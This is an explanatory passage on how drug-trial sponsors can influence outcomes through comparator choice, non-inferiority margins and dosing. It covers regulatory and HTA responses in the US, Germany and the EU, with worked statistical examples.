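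Sponsors can also benefit from differences in care between countries, because they choose where to recruit. If the best drug is unavailable in a country, a trial there can use an older comparator without denying participants care they would otherwise receive. In *Analysis of control arms in oncology randomised trials in Brazil*, Sanches, Fadul and colleagues (2025) note that poorer countries now take part in more international cancer trials, and that disparities in treatment have raised ethical concerns about control arms that receive less than the established standard of care.

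### The same drug in both roles

Even a well-chosen comparator may do worse than it should if the doctors in the trial are less committed to it. Haslam and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing cancer drugs' results in the trials that led to their approval with their results in later trials where they were the comparator. In the 23 cases they found, the median time on treatment was 6.0 months when the drug was new and 4.9 months when it was the comparator. Median progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, fell from 7.0 to 5.5 months.

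For example, patients took the liver cancer drug sorafenib for a median of 5.3 months in its own trial, but for 3.7 and 2.8 months in two later trials of competing drugs. Only 1 of the 23 later trials was blinded, so doctors usually knew which patients were on the older drug and could move them off it sooner. Some trials also let patients switch to the new drug once their cancer had progressed, which gave doctors a reason to declare progression early.

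Haslam and colleagues' own count casts doubt on their conclusion that there is a bias in favour of the newer drug. When a drug was the comparator, treatment was shorter in 11 cases and longer in 12, close to the even split expected by chance. Treatment with sunitinib, a kidney cancer drug, lasted longer in three of the four later trials that used it as a comparator. The researchers had too few cases to test for significance and had to estimate some of the treatment times. Doctors may also reasonably stop an older drug sooner because better treatments now exist for the patient to try next.

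### Who can insist on a better comparator

FDA has little formal power to demand an active comparator. Under US law, a company must show that its drug is safe and effective, but not that it is better than others on the market. Dunn and colleagues point out that approval does not require active comparisons, which has probably encouraged placebo trials. FDA also usually cannot halt a placebo trial over its design, because such a trial can meet the sponsor's stated objectives.

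FDA can still object when the company applies for approval. In February 2022, its cancer advisers opposed approving sintilimab, a lung cancer drug. One of their reasons, according to Zhang and colleagues, was that the trial had compared it with chemotherapy instead of the immunotherapy already authorised in the United States. But FDA sometimes accepts a weak comparator, as it did in the 16 approvals that Hilal and colleagues identified, 15 of which were regular rather than accelerated.

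Public health insurers have more reason to insist, because they must decide whether a new drug is worth more than the one they already pay for. Many countries have agencies that advise on this, and their work is called health technology assessment. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which represents doctors, hospitals and insurers, names an "appropriate comparator therapy" for each new drug. The company submits evidence comparing its drug with that therapy. A scientific institute, IQWiG, usually assesses the evidence, and the G-BA then decides how much benefit the drug adds.

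A drug can be effective and still do badly in this process. Lecanemab delays the progress of early Alzheimer's disease by some months. Rhein-Zeitung's *Kein Zusatznutzen?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the G-BA found no proven added benefit over older drugs that treat only the symptoms. The committee's chairman stressed that this did not mean the drug was useless. But the rating strongly influences the price that insurers will agree to, and lecanemab cost about a hundred times as much as the older drugs' €20 to €30 a month.

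The G-BA cannot make a company run a particular trial, but it can make the lack of one expensive, which gives a company with a good drug a reason to choose a demanding comparator. This can be practical even when the best treatment varies from patient to patient, though companies often object that it is not. IQWiG's *Encorafenib bei Darmkrebs* (2026) describes an example, BREAKWATER, which tested the drug encorafenib for advanced bowel cancer. Control patients could receive any of six chemotherapy regimens of different intensity, and doctors used all six. IQWiG found signs of a considerable added benefit, mainly because patients on encorafenib lived much longer. Its head of cancer drug assessment said that manufacturers often fail to supply suitable data when the comparator has to be chosen for each patient, and that BREAKWATER showed it could be done.

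Germany makes an exception for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. The G-BA's *Tagesordnung 59. Sitzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026), an annotated meeting agenda, explains that approval itself counts as proof of added benefit until sales to public insurers pass €30 million. Until then, the G-BA decides only how large the benefit is. The maker of an orphan drug therefore has less to gain from comparing it with an active treatment.

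### Eight questions about tovorafenib

Since January 2025, EU countries have also assessed some new drugs jointly. The member states set the questions, specifying for each a group of patients, the drug, a comparator and the outcomes. The company must then supply whatever evidence it has. The system began with new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. According to Vidal's *Médicament : publication du tout premier rapport d'évaluation conjointe européenne* (2026), the system will cover all orphan drugs from 2028 and all new drugs from 2030. National authorities must take due account of each report, but they still decide price and payment themselves.

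The first report, the European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026), appeared on 9 June. Tovorafenib is a drug for low-grade glioma, the most common type of brain tumour in children. It is used for tumours with certain changes in the BRAF gene after at least one earlier drug treatment has failed. The EU authorised it in April 2026 based on FIREFLY-1, a trial with 77 patients in its main group and no control group.

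The member states had asked eight questions. *Access in all areas?* (2026), a commentary on the report, calls this modest because industry analysts had warned of thirty or more for some drugs. The comparators included single drugs, combinations and "individualized treatment", in which the choice depends on the patient.

| Patients | Questions | Comparative evidence from the company |
|---|---|---|
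| Everyone eligible for the drug | 1 to 4 | None |
| Patients over 1 year old with the BRAF V600E mutation | 5 and 6 | Question 5: an indirect comparison with dabrafenib plus trametinib. Question 6: none |
| Patients with other BRAF changes | 7 and 8 | Question 7: an indirect comparison with trametinib, which the assessors excluded. Question 8: none |

Six questions therefore had no comparative data. The company had looked for records of similar patients on other treatments to use as a control group, but found no suitable source. One American database looked promising but had too few patients with the right BRAF changes and too little follow-up. For question 7, the only evidence on trametinib came from conference abstracts. The assessors do not normally accept abstracts, because these contain too little detail to check, and refused to make an exception for a rare disease.

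For question 5, the company gave some FIREFLY-1 patients more weight than others, so that on average they resembled the patients in a small trial of dabrafenib plus trametinib. It then compared the results as if both groups had been in one trial. This can work only if the weighting captures every difference that affects the outcome, because there was no randomization and the two trials shared no control group. The company could not adjust for tumour type, tumour location or earlier chemotherapy. Only a dozen tovorafenib patients had the relevant mutation, and after weighting they provided about as much information as six unweighted patients would.

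The only nominally significant result, on progression-free survival, favoured the comparator. The proportions of patients whose tumours shrank did not clearly favour either treatment, and there were no comparative data on symptoms or quality of life. According to the report, these results should not be read as effects of the drug. They do not show that tovorafenib is worse than the comparator, but they provide no evidence that it is better.

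The company's share of the blame is debatable. The disease is rare, and the assessors themselves said that Europe had no established standard treatment for these patients. However, *Beyond the headlines*, an analysis by the consultancy Lumanity, notes that the company had cited five European guidelines and assessments with recommendations. FIREFLY-1 also began before the new rules applied. The member states could name the comparators they wanted, but by then it was too late to randomize the patients.

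Companies now planning trials know they will face these questions. Whether they design trials to answer them will depend on what they stand to lose if they don't. *Access in all areas?* warns that some insurers may treat the lack of proven benefit as grounds for a low price. However, tovorafenib should qualify for Germany's orphan drug exception, in which case the law will treat its added benefit as proven until sales pass €30 million, whatever the joint report found.

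## Non-inferiority trials and the margin they allow

In a non-inferiority trial, a company tests its drug against an active comparator and only has to show that the drug is not worse by more than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Companies usually choose this design when a placebo would be unethical. A new drug that works nearly as well may also be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. In its protocol, the company makes the first proposal for how much worse is acceptable.

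### How a trial shows that a drug is "not worse"

Most trials start from the null hypothesis (the claim that the researchers try to reject) that the new drug is no better than the comparator. As in the earlier heart attack example, a finding of no significant difference does not show that the drugs are alike. A non-inferiority trial starts from a different null hypothesis, that the new drug is worse by at least the margin:

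comparator's effect − new drug's effect ≥ margin

The researchers estimate this difference and its 95% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they reject the null hypothesis and call the new drug non-inferior. A drug that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose a trial compares a new blood pressure drug with an old one, using a margin of 3 points. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for how much worse it is runs from −1 to 2.5 points, and fails if the interval runs from −1 to 4. It also passes if the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5, even though that result shows it is significantly worse. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case like this, and stresses that a successful trial shows that a drug is effective, not that it is as effective as the comparator.

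Trials can also use a margin to test for harm. The margin is then the increase in risk that the trial must rule out. For heart risk in diabetes drugs, FDA set limits of 1.8 and 1.3 on the risk ratio.

### Where the margin comes from

A non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo group, so researchers estimate the comparator's effect by pooling its older placebo-controlled trials and, to be cautious, taking the lower end of the confidence interval. Suppose the standard blood pressure drug beat placebo by 8 points, with an interval from 6 to 10. The researchers would then take its effect to be at least 6 points, and 6 is the largest margin that could show that the new drug works at all. They then decide how much of that effect patients could acceptably lose. If the new drug must preserve half of the 6 points, the margin is 3.

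The FDA used this method for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that the comparator, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Preserving half of that lower bound gave a margin of 1.05 points, which meant accepting the possibility of about one extra death per 100 patients. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in deaths as large as the margin, and the FDA approved reteplase.

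This method assumes that the comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. FDA describes a disease in which treatment once failed in 80% of patients on placebo and 60% of those on the standard drug, a difference of 20 points. If care has improved and the rates are now 20% and 15%, a useless drug would be only 5 points worse than the standard one and would easily satisfy a 20-point margin. A margin set as a ratio of risks avoids this problem if the standard drug's relative benefit has stayed the same. FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs because deaths among untreated heart attack patients had been falling.

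Choosing how much of the effect must be preserved requires judgment. Large heart disease trials usually require half, partly because requiring more would make them impractically large. Antibiotics have large effects, and their trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points. Companies objected that FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined this clinical margin vaguely and subjectively, but according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version offered no new definition.

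### What a wider margin saves

If the two drugs are equally effective, a trial with 90% power needs roughly

patients in each group = 21 × (standard deviation / margin)²

where the standard deviation measures how much individual patients' results vary. Because the margin is squared, doubling it cuts the trial to a quarter of the size. The table assumes a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Margin | Patients in each group | Chance of passing if equally effective | Chance if 1.5 points worse | Chance if 3 points worse |
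|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 1,344 | 90% | 2.5% | almost none |
| 3 points | 336 | 90% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 6 points | 84 | 90% | 68% | 37% |

A trial that passes with the 3-point margin gives a reader strong evidence that the new drug matches the old one rather than being 3 points worse, because a pass is 36 times as likely if the drugs match. With the 6-point margin, a pass is only about 2.5 times as likely, although both trials would report that the drug was non-inferior. The wider margin lets the company enrol three-quarters fewer patients and gives it a better chance of passing if its drug is somewhat worse.

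A company that is confident in its drug can more easily accept a strict margin. A trial with a 3-point margin needs 189 patients in each group if the new drug is really 1 point better than the standard one, but 756 if it is 1 point worse.

### Why careless trials succeed

Carelessness usually hurts the sponsor of a superiority trial because it hides the difference the sponsor wants to find, but it can make a non-inferiority trial succeed for the same reason.

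Suppose the standard drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points and the new one by 4. In the trial with 336 patients per group and a 3-point margin, the new drug would almost never pass. But if half the patients in each group stopped taking their tablets and got no benefit, the average effects would fall to 4 and 2 points. The difference would then be 2 points, and the new drug would pass nearly one time in five. If nobody took the tablets, it would pass 90% of the time.

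Measurement errors can also make two drugs look more alike than they are, which can help the sponsor show non-inferiority. If doctors mistake 20% of cures for failures and 20% of failures for cures, a true difference of 10 percentage points in cure rates shrinks to 6. Random error in blood pressure readings, however, makes non-inferiority harder to show, because it widens the confidence interval without shrinking the average difference.

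A new drug also passes more easily when the comparator works badly in the trial. If the standard drug lowers blood pressure by only 2 points in the patients the company enrols, a useless drug is only 2 points worse and again passes nearly one time in five. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, which is why the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials may be uninformative in conditions such as depression and pain.

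Extra treatment can also hide a difference between two drugs. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) notes that patients on the weaker drug may take more additional medicines, which make up for its weakness. Researchers have often tried to deal with such problems by analysing only the patients who followed the protocol. But excluding the other patients can undo the balance that randomization created between the groups, and the draft advises against relying on this analysis by default.

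None of these problems has to be deliberate. Still, a sponsor has less financial reason to prevent them when they make success more likely.

### A series of slightly worse drugs

A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may become the comparator for the next one, and effectiveness can decline with each step, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose the original drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points and each trial allows a 3-point margin. A drug that is 1.5 points worse than its comparator has a 37% chance of passing. If three such drugs passed in succession, they would lower blood pressure by 6.5, 5 and 3.5 points, so the third would have less than half the original effect even though every trial had succeeded.

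Testing each new drug against the original would prevent most of the decline. When similar drugs differ considerably in their effects, the FDA suggests using the one with the largest effect as the comparator. Recalculating the margin also helps. The second drug's advantage over placebo is smaller and less certain than the first drug's, so a drug tested against it should have to meet a stricter margin. The danger is greatest when companies keep the old margin but use a newer, weaker comparator.

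### How often companies succeed

The best-known count of results comes from Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*. They searched PubMed for trial reports from 2011, took a random half, and selected 319 trials that compared active treatments in at least 100 patients. Industry funded 182 of these trials, and those 182 included 82% of all the patients. They defined industry funding broadly, to include trials where an author worked for a company, received its grants or held its stock.

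In 249 of the 319 trials, different companies owned the treatments being compared. But only 23 trials had more than one company as a sponsor, and rival owners jointly funded a comparison of their own products in only three. As with the trials registered in 2006, companies rarely gave a competitor a say in the design.

Flacco and colleagues counted a result as favourable if the new treatment was significantly better in a superiority trial or met the margin in a non-inferiority trial. They also included equivalence trials, in which the difference must stay within a margin in both directions. After adjustment for design and trial size, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding as without it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The trials counted as not industry-funded included 50 that did not report their funding. The odds of a favourable result were 3.2 times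 as high in non-inferiority and equivalence trials as in superiority trials.

| Favourable results | Superiority trials | Non-inferiority and equivalence trials |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded | about 75% | 55 of 57 (96%) |
| All others | about 60% | 20 of 28 (71%) |

The figures for industry-funded superiority trials and for all the other trials follow by subtraction from the published totals.

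The 55 successes could have an innocent explanation. By the time a company runs a large trial against a rival's drug, it has seen its own earlier results and can drop a drug that looks inferior. The FDA notes that the two drugs in a non-inferiority trial usually work in similar ways, so we would expect similar results. If all 57 new treatments had been exactly as good as their comparators and every trial had 90% power, about 51 would have succeeded on average. The probability of 55 or more successes would have been about 7%, which is low but not astonishing. The new drugs may also have been slightly better than the old ones.

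Flacco and colleagues list four possible explanations for the success rate: more rigorous trials, better selection of drugs to test, designs that favour the sponsor, and unpublished failures. They could not say how much each contributed, so the success rate does not show that companies rigged these trials. Industry-funded trials had a median of 419 patients, compared with 212 in trials funded only by non-profit institutions, and were registered more often.

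But similarity between the drugs cannot justify a wide margin. A company that knows its drug is very close to the comparator could also pass a test with a strict margin if it enrolled more patients. The results of the 57 trials are good evidence that the new treatments were nearly as effective as the old ones or better if the margins were strict, but much weaker evidence if they were wide. Flacco and colleagues did not collect data on the margins, so we cannot tell from their study which they were.

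### How companies and researchers justify the margin

Margins vary widely in cancer research. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* examined 285 trials. Among the 192 that measured the time to an event such as death, the median margin was a hazard ratio of 1.29, so a typical trial had to rule out a 29% increase in the event rate. Margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, the highest of which would allow the rate to double. Some of this variation is reasonable, since patients may accept a larger loss of benefit if the new treatment is much less toxic.

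Researchers often set the margin by expert judgment instead of calculating it. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* found 68 trials whose margins were not based on the comparator's historical results, and 42 of them relied on expert opinion. Publicly funded researchers do something similar. The trial news site MedPath reports on a review of publicly funded trials in which 49 of 62 justifications rested on clinical relevance and only 13 on statistical considerations. A weak justification therefore does not in itself indicate commercial motives.

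Outsiders often cannot check whether the margin was fixed in advance. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined 266 non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015, 60% of them funded mainly by industry. Only 8 (3%) stated the margin at registration. Of the 208 later published as non-inferiority trials, 94% reported the margin but only 41% justified it. Among 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, most of them academic, 9% stated the margin at registration.

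A sponsor could exploit this gap by widening the margin after seeing the results. Reinaud and colleagues found no sign of this in the five trials with a margin reported both at registration and in print, but five trials are too few to be reassuring. They cite an earlier comparison of protocols sent to ethics committees with the published articles, in which 9% of the margins did not match. They did not check the protocols of the trials in their own study, so regulators and ethics committees may have known margins that were missing from the public registry.

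European regulators now propose stricter rules. FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. Under EMA's draft, a company planning a trial could not justify a wider margin with an advantage that it only expects the drug to have. It would have to demonstrate the advantage first, and regulators would then weigh it against any loss of efficacy. Preserving a fixed fraction of the comparator's effect would also not be enough to justify a margin clinically, because losing half of a very large benefit could seriously harm patients.

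EMA's draft, on which consultation closed on 31 May 2026, also deals with the case where no trial of practical size could rule out a meaningful loss of benefit. It says that a company should then acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate efficacy to the expected standard, rather than choose an arbitrary margin because that margin is achievable. FDA accepts practicality as one reason for preserving only half of the effect in heart disease trials.

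## The choice of dose, for the rival drug and the sponsor's own

A sponsor that tests its drug against the best available treatment still has to decide what dose of each drug to give. A drug's benefit usually rises with the dose and then levels off, while its side effects go on rising. A rival drug will therefore look weak if patients get too little of it and toxic if they get too much.

### A drug tested against itself

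Suppose an antipsychotic (a drug for schizophrenia and similar illnesses) lowers patients' symptom scores, compared with placebo, by

benefit in points = 20 × dose / (dose + 2)

where the dose is in milligrams a day. Suppose also that each extra milligram gives another 3% of patients a tremor.

| Daily dose | Benefit over placebo | Patients with a tremor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 6.7 points | 3% |
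| 4 mg | 13.3 points | 12% |
| 12 mg | 17.1 points | 36% |

Another company makes an exact copy of this drug, sells it under a different name, and tests 4 mg of the copy against the original. Patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the company sets the original's dose at 1 mg, a trial with 189 patients per group has a 90% chance of showing that the copy works better. At equal doses, the chance would be 2.5%.

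If the company sets the original's dose at 12 mg instead, 65 patients in each group are enough for a 90% chance of showing that the copy causes less tremor. The original works better at that dose, by almost 4 points, but a trial of this size has only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. The company could then truthfully report that its drug was better tolerated and that efficacy did not differ significantly.

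The win against the 1 mg dose mostly reflects the doses and is almost no evidence that the copy is a better drug. An identical drug would win 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a better drug over an identical one is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

### Antipsychotics that beat one another

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and 30 of those were suitable for a blinded test. The researchers removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts, and two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial rated which drug the abstract favoured.

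The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%), and in 19 of the 21 that were peer-reviewed (90%). The two doctors agreed on the winner every time. If each abstract had been equally likely to favour either drug, the sponsor's drug would come out ahead in 27 or more of the 30 about four times in a million.

Trials comparing the same two drugs had different winners depending on which manufacturer sponsored them. This makes it hard to argue that sponsors win because they have better drugs. A company's drug may well be better than placebo, but olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone overall. If two rival companies each ran the same number of fair trials comparing their drugs, we would expect sponsors to win about half of them.

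But opposite winners can have other causes. One drug may be better for symptoms and worse for weight, so an abstract's conclusion depends on which of these the company chose to measure or emphasise. Companies may also have left trials unpublished when their own drug did worse.

Two of the researchers then read the full reports for features that could have helped the sponsor, and they repeatedly noted the choice of dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders, such as tremor and stiffness, with no added benefit. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, and less in elderly patients, while its competitors consistently used higher doses of the drug in theirs.

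| Drug | Daily dose in the American Psychiatric Association's guideline | Daily dose in trials that Heres and colleagues criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 2 to 8 mg | up to 10 or 12 mg allowed |
| Olanzapine | 10 to 30 mg | no more than 15 mg allowed |
| Clozapine | 150 to 600 mg | average below 400 mg |

Only the risperidone doses fall outside the guideline. The cap on olanzapine in trials against aripiprazole and ziprasidone is within the official range but excludes the 20 mg dose that Heres and colleagues consider the most effective. The low clozapine doses appeared in trials against olanzapine and risperidone. Some of those trials enrolled patients whose illness had resisted other drugs, and earlier studies had found that such patients did well on 600 or even 900 mg.

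How fast doctors raise the dose also affects a trial's results. They have to increase risperidone and clozapine in steps, but can start olanzapine at its full dose. In a short trial, patients on a drug that needs a slow increase spend part of the time on too low a dose, which makes the drug look less effective. Raising the dose faster may cause more side effects. Giving everyone a fixed dose avoids the problem, but it stops doctors from adjusting treatment to the patient as they would in practice.

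Companies can often defend a dose by pointing to the rival drug's package insert, the source of many of these ranges. But Heres and colleagues consider the insert a poor guide for antipsychotics. They suggest that the sponsor ask the rival company for a dose range and a schedule for reaching it. This would cost very little, and nobody has a stronger interest than the rival company in seeing its drug used properly. Sponsors could also take advice from outside experts and name them in the report.

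Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof any of these choices affected a result. They called many of the doses debatable rather than clearly wrong, and said that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether it mattered. The two researchers who looked for bias also knew who had sponsored each trial, and they were looking for choices that helped the sponsor, so they may have missed some that hurt it. In one of the five trials criticised for their risperidone doses, the data were collected and reported with no company input.

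Some indirect evidence suggests that dose can change which drug does better in a comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants, and clozapine beat risperidone in trials that used more than 400 mg of clozapine a day. Nobody assigned trials to high or low doses at random, so the high-dose trials may have differed from the low-dose ones in other ways.

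### What an independent trial found

The best independent check on these rankings is SINO, a Chinese trial run without industry involvement and reported in *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It randomized 3,067 patients in 32 hospitals to one of seven drugs for six weeks. Doctors could adjust the doses, and the people who scored the symptoms did not know which drug each patient was taking. Stefan Leucht, who had also worked on the 2006 review, co-authored the paper.

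Olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptom scores by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than aripiprazole, quetiapine and ziprasidone did. Neither was significantly better than haloperidol or perphenazine, both much older drugs.

The drugs ranked differently on side effects. According to Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?*, 8% of patients on quetiapine and 9% on olanzapine had movement disorders, compared with 26 to 55% on the other five drugs. Risperidone raised the hormone prolactin above normal in 95% of patients, and aripiprazole in 10%. Olanzapine caused the most weight gain.

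Several companies could therefore design a fair trial that their own drug would win. For example, olanzapine's maker could compare its drug with quetiapine on symptoms, and quetiapine's maker could compare them on weight. This choice of outcome may explain some of the contradictory abstracts without any unfair doses, but it cannot explain opposite results on the same outcome. In *Schizophrenia*, a commentary for psychiatrists on the trial, Freudenreich (2026) describes the differences in efficacy as small. When the real differences are small, even a slightly unfair dose might change how the drugs rank.

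SINO covered only younger Chinese inpatients over six weeks, but its results largely agree with those of earlier trials elsewhere. Independent researchers also have trouble choosing equivalent doses. In CATIE, an earlier American trial run without industry control, olanzapine again did relatively well, and some critics attributed this to its dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* explains that psychiatrists generally treat 20.1 mg of olanzapine as equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but patients on ziprasidone averaged 112.8 mg, or 30% less. A publicly funded team can make this mistake, but it has no financial reason to favour a particular drug.

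### Arthritis drugs and antifungals

*A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon and colleagues, 1994) examined 56 arthritis trials linked to a manufacturer. The reports rated the manufacturer's drug as equal to the comparison drug in 40 trials and better in 16, and never as worse. When the doses were not equivalent, the manufacturer's drug was usually given at the higher dose. The James Lind Library's essay on unfair comparisons, *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits*, also uses arthritis drugs as its example of a rival tested at too low a dose.

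Of the 22 trials whose reports named one drug as less toxic, 19 favoured the manufacturer's drug, even though a higher dose should cause more side effects. The data supported the claim in only 12 of the 22, so some of the advantage came from how the companies or their researchers described the results. Rochon and colleagues found only nine publications with no link to a manufacturer, too few to show whether independent researchers did any better.

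A high dose of the rival drug is more useful to a company whose selling point is safety. Celecoxib was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib*, a review of 31 trial reports supplied by Pfizer, notes that patients in the comparison groups took the older drugs at the maximum licensed dose, such as 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day. Such high doses make it harder for celecoxib to match the older drugs on pain relief but easier for it to look better on side effects.

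Companies don't always choose the dose that most favours their own product. According to *Discontinuation rates in clinical trials in musculoskeletal pain*, two trials of the painkiller etoricoxib gave osteoarthritis patients 90 mg a day, one and a half times the recommended maximum for that disease. The higher dose would have made the drug's harms easier to detect.

The way patients take a drug can matter more than the dose. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (Johansen and Gotzsche, 1999) reviewed trials comparing a new antifungal drug, fluconazole, with amphotericin B in cancer patients who had too few white blood cells to fight infection. Doctors normally give amphotericin B into a vein because the gut absorbs it poorly, but 79% of the patients assigned to it in these trials took it by mouth. Three large trials also combined the results for amphotericin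 B with those for nystatin, which was no better than placebo in such patients.

Even so, fluconazole and amphotericin B, mostly given by mouth, had similar effects in the 13 trials that Johansen and Gotzsche could pool. Matching a poorly absorbed form of the older drug is weak evidence of fluconazole's effectiveness, and it does little to show how fluconazole compares with amphotericin B given properly. The researchers asked the trial authors and the manufacturer for the missing details but did not get them.

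*Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) describes a later trial that again compared voriconazole with amphotericin B, this time against a dangerous mould infection. Pfizer planned 84 days of treatment, but the protocol did not require the drugs that doctors usually give beforehand to reduce reactions to the infusion, or the fluids and salts that protect the kidneys. Patients stayed on voriconazole for an average of 77 days and on amphotericin B for an average of 10.

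Some of that gap may reflect amphotericin B's real toxicity, but because the trial omitted the usual precautions, nobody can say how much. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at 18 later articles that cited the trial's main conclusions. None criticised the trial's design, and only one mentioned concerns about the different lengths of treatment.

### How common are unusual doses?

These examples come from researchers who were looking for problems, so they cannot show how often sponsors choose unfair doses. Jain, Zauderer and colleagues (2024) studied cancer trials more systematically in *Evaluation of the study of control arms in randomized clinical trials*. They called a version of a drug regimen standard if it had succeeded as the experimental treatment in a phase 3 trial more than a year before its use as a control. By this definition, 2,228 of 3,492 control treatments (64%) were non-standard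 in their dose, schedule or route. Of 97 trials that used docetaxel, a common chemotherapy drug, as the control, 60 gave the established dose every three weeks, while 27 others used a total of 19 variants.

Trials with non-standard controls succeeded slightly less often than trials with standard ones (42% compared with 45%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If non-standard controls were usually weaker, the trials that used them should have succeeded more often, so this is evidence against a large, general effect of tampering with the control dose. However, the comparison combines higher and lower doses, and company and academic trials, so it could hide a real advantage for some sponsors. In psychiatric drug trials, Oostrom found similar doses across funders.

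### Why cancer drugs reached patients at the highest tolerable dose

Companies also choose the dose of their own drug, and their usual mistake has been to set it too high. In the earlier example, raising the dose from 4 to 12 mg would cut the number of patients needed to show that the drug works better than placebo from about 47 to 29 in each group, but would triple the rate of tremor. A company that mainly needs to show a benefit may prefer the higher dose, especially in a fatal disease where doctors and regulators accept severe side effects.

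In cancer, the practice began with chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* explains that researchers assumed benefit and toxicity would keep rising with the dose. In phase 1, they gave each successive small group of patients a larger dose until side effects became unacceptable. They then tested the highest tolerable dose in phase 2, often without a control group or a second dose for comparison.

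This made less sense for targeted drugs, which block a particular molecule in the cancer cell. Once the drug has blocked nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose can add side effects without much more benefit. Patients also take many of these drugs for a long time. *TODO*, a paper proposing a new trial design, notes that early trials follow patients too briefly to reveal all the long-term toxicity. It also explains that sponsors preferred the higher dose anyway because patients are scarce, their need is urgent, and a higher dose seems more likely to work.

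Dose changes after approval suggest that companies and regulators often get the first recommended dose wrong, and not only in cancer. Relias Media's *Studies find new drug dosages often too high* reports on a study of 354 drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 1999. The recommended dose later changed for 21% of them, and most changes were reductions for safety. Drugs approved in the late 1990s were over three times as likely to need a change as those from the early 1980s.

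The increase may partly reflect closer scrutiny. In The Pharma Letter's *US educated consumers and Rx dosing changes*, Carl Peck, one of the FDA researchers who presented similar figures at a conference, says that alert patients were talking to their doctors, who then talked to the agency and the companies. When a dose is lowered after approval, much of the evidence of benefit comes from a dose that patients no longer take.

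*Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* gives newer figures for cancer. Between 2010 and 2022, 21 new cancer drugs, or 15%, had their dose re-evaluated after approval because of safety concerns. In a similar count for 2012 to 2022, the FDA had required companies to study lower or alternative doses of 29 out of 165 drugs. The companies took around five years to meet these requirements. Both counts cover drugs whose dose was in doubt, whether or not it turned out to be too high.

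Doubts about a dose can be hard to resolve, as they were with Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib. FDA approved it in 2021 at 960 mg a day, although patients had similar amounts of the drug in their blood at doses as low as 180 mg. As a condition of approval, FDA required Amgen to compare 960 mg with 240 mg. In a randomized comparison of 209 patients, tumours shrank in 33% of those on the higher dose and 25% of those on the lower one.

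The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of the lower dose to 20 in favour of the higher. The higher dose may therefore be considerably better or no better. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference between 33% and 25%, a trial would need about 670 patients in each group, more than six times as many as Amgen enrolled. In late 2023, the FDA accepted that the company had met the requirement, and the recommended dose stayed at 960 mg.

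### Project Optimus

The FDA's cancer centre launched Project Optimus in 2021 to settle the dose before approval instead of afterwards. According to Citeline's *Cancer Drug Dose Optimization Benefits Include Better Pivotal Trial Retention*, the agency asks companies to run randomized studies of at least two doses early in development. The FDA published its final guidance in August 2024.

Companies and patients worried that the extra studies would delay new drugs. FDA officials and industry representatives replied that a better dose would make the pivotal trials more likely to succeed and reduce the risk of withdrawing a drug because of its toxicity. If they are right, companies have their own reasons to compare doses. But a company must pay for the comparison before it sees any benefit, and a competitor that skips it may reach the market first. Requiring every company to compare doses reduces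 that disadvantage.

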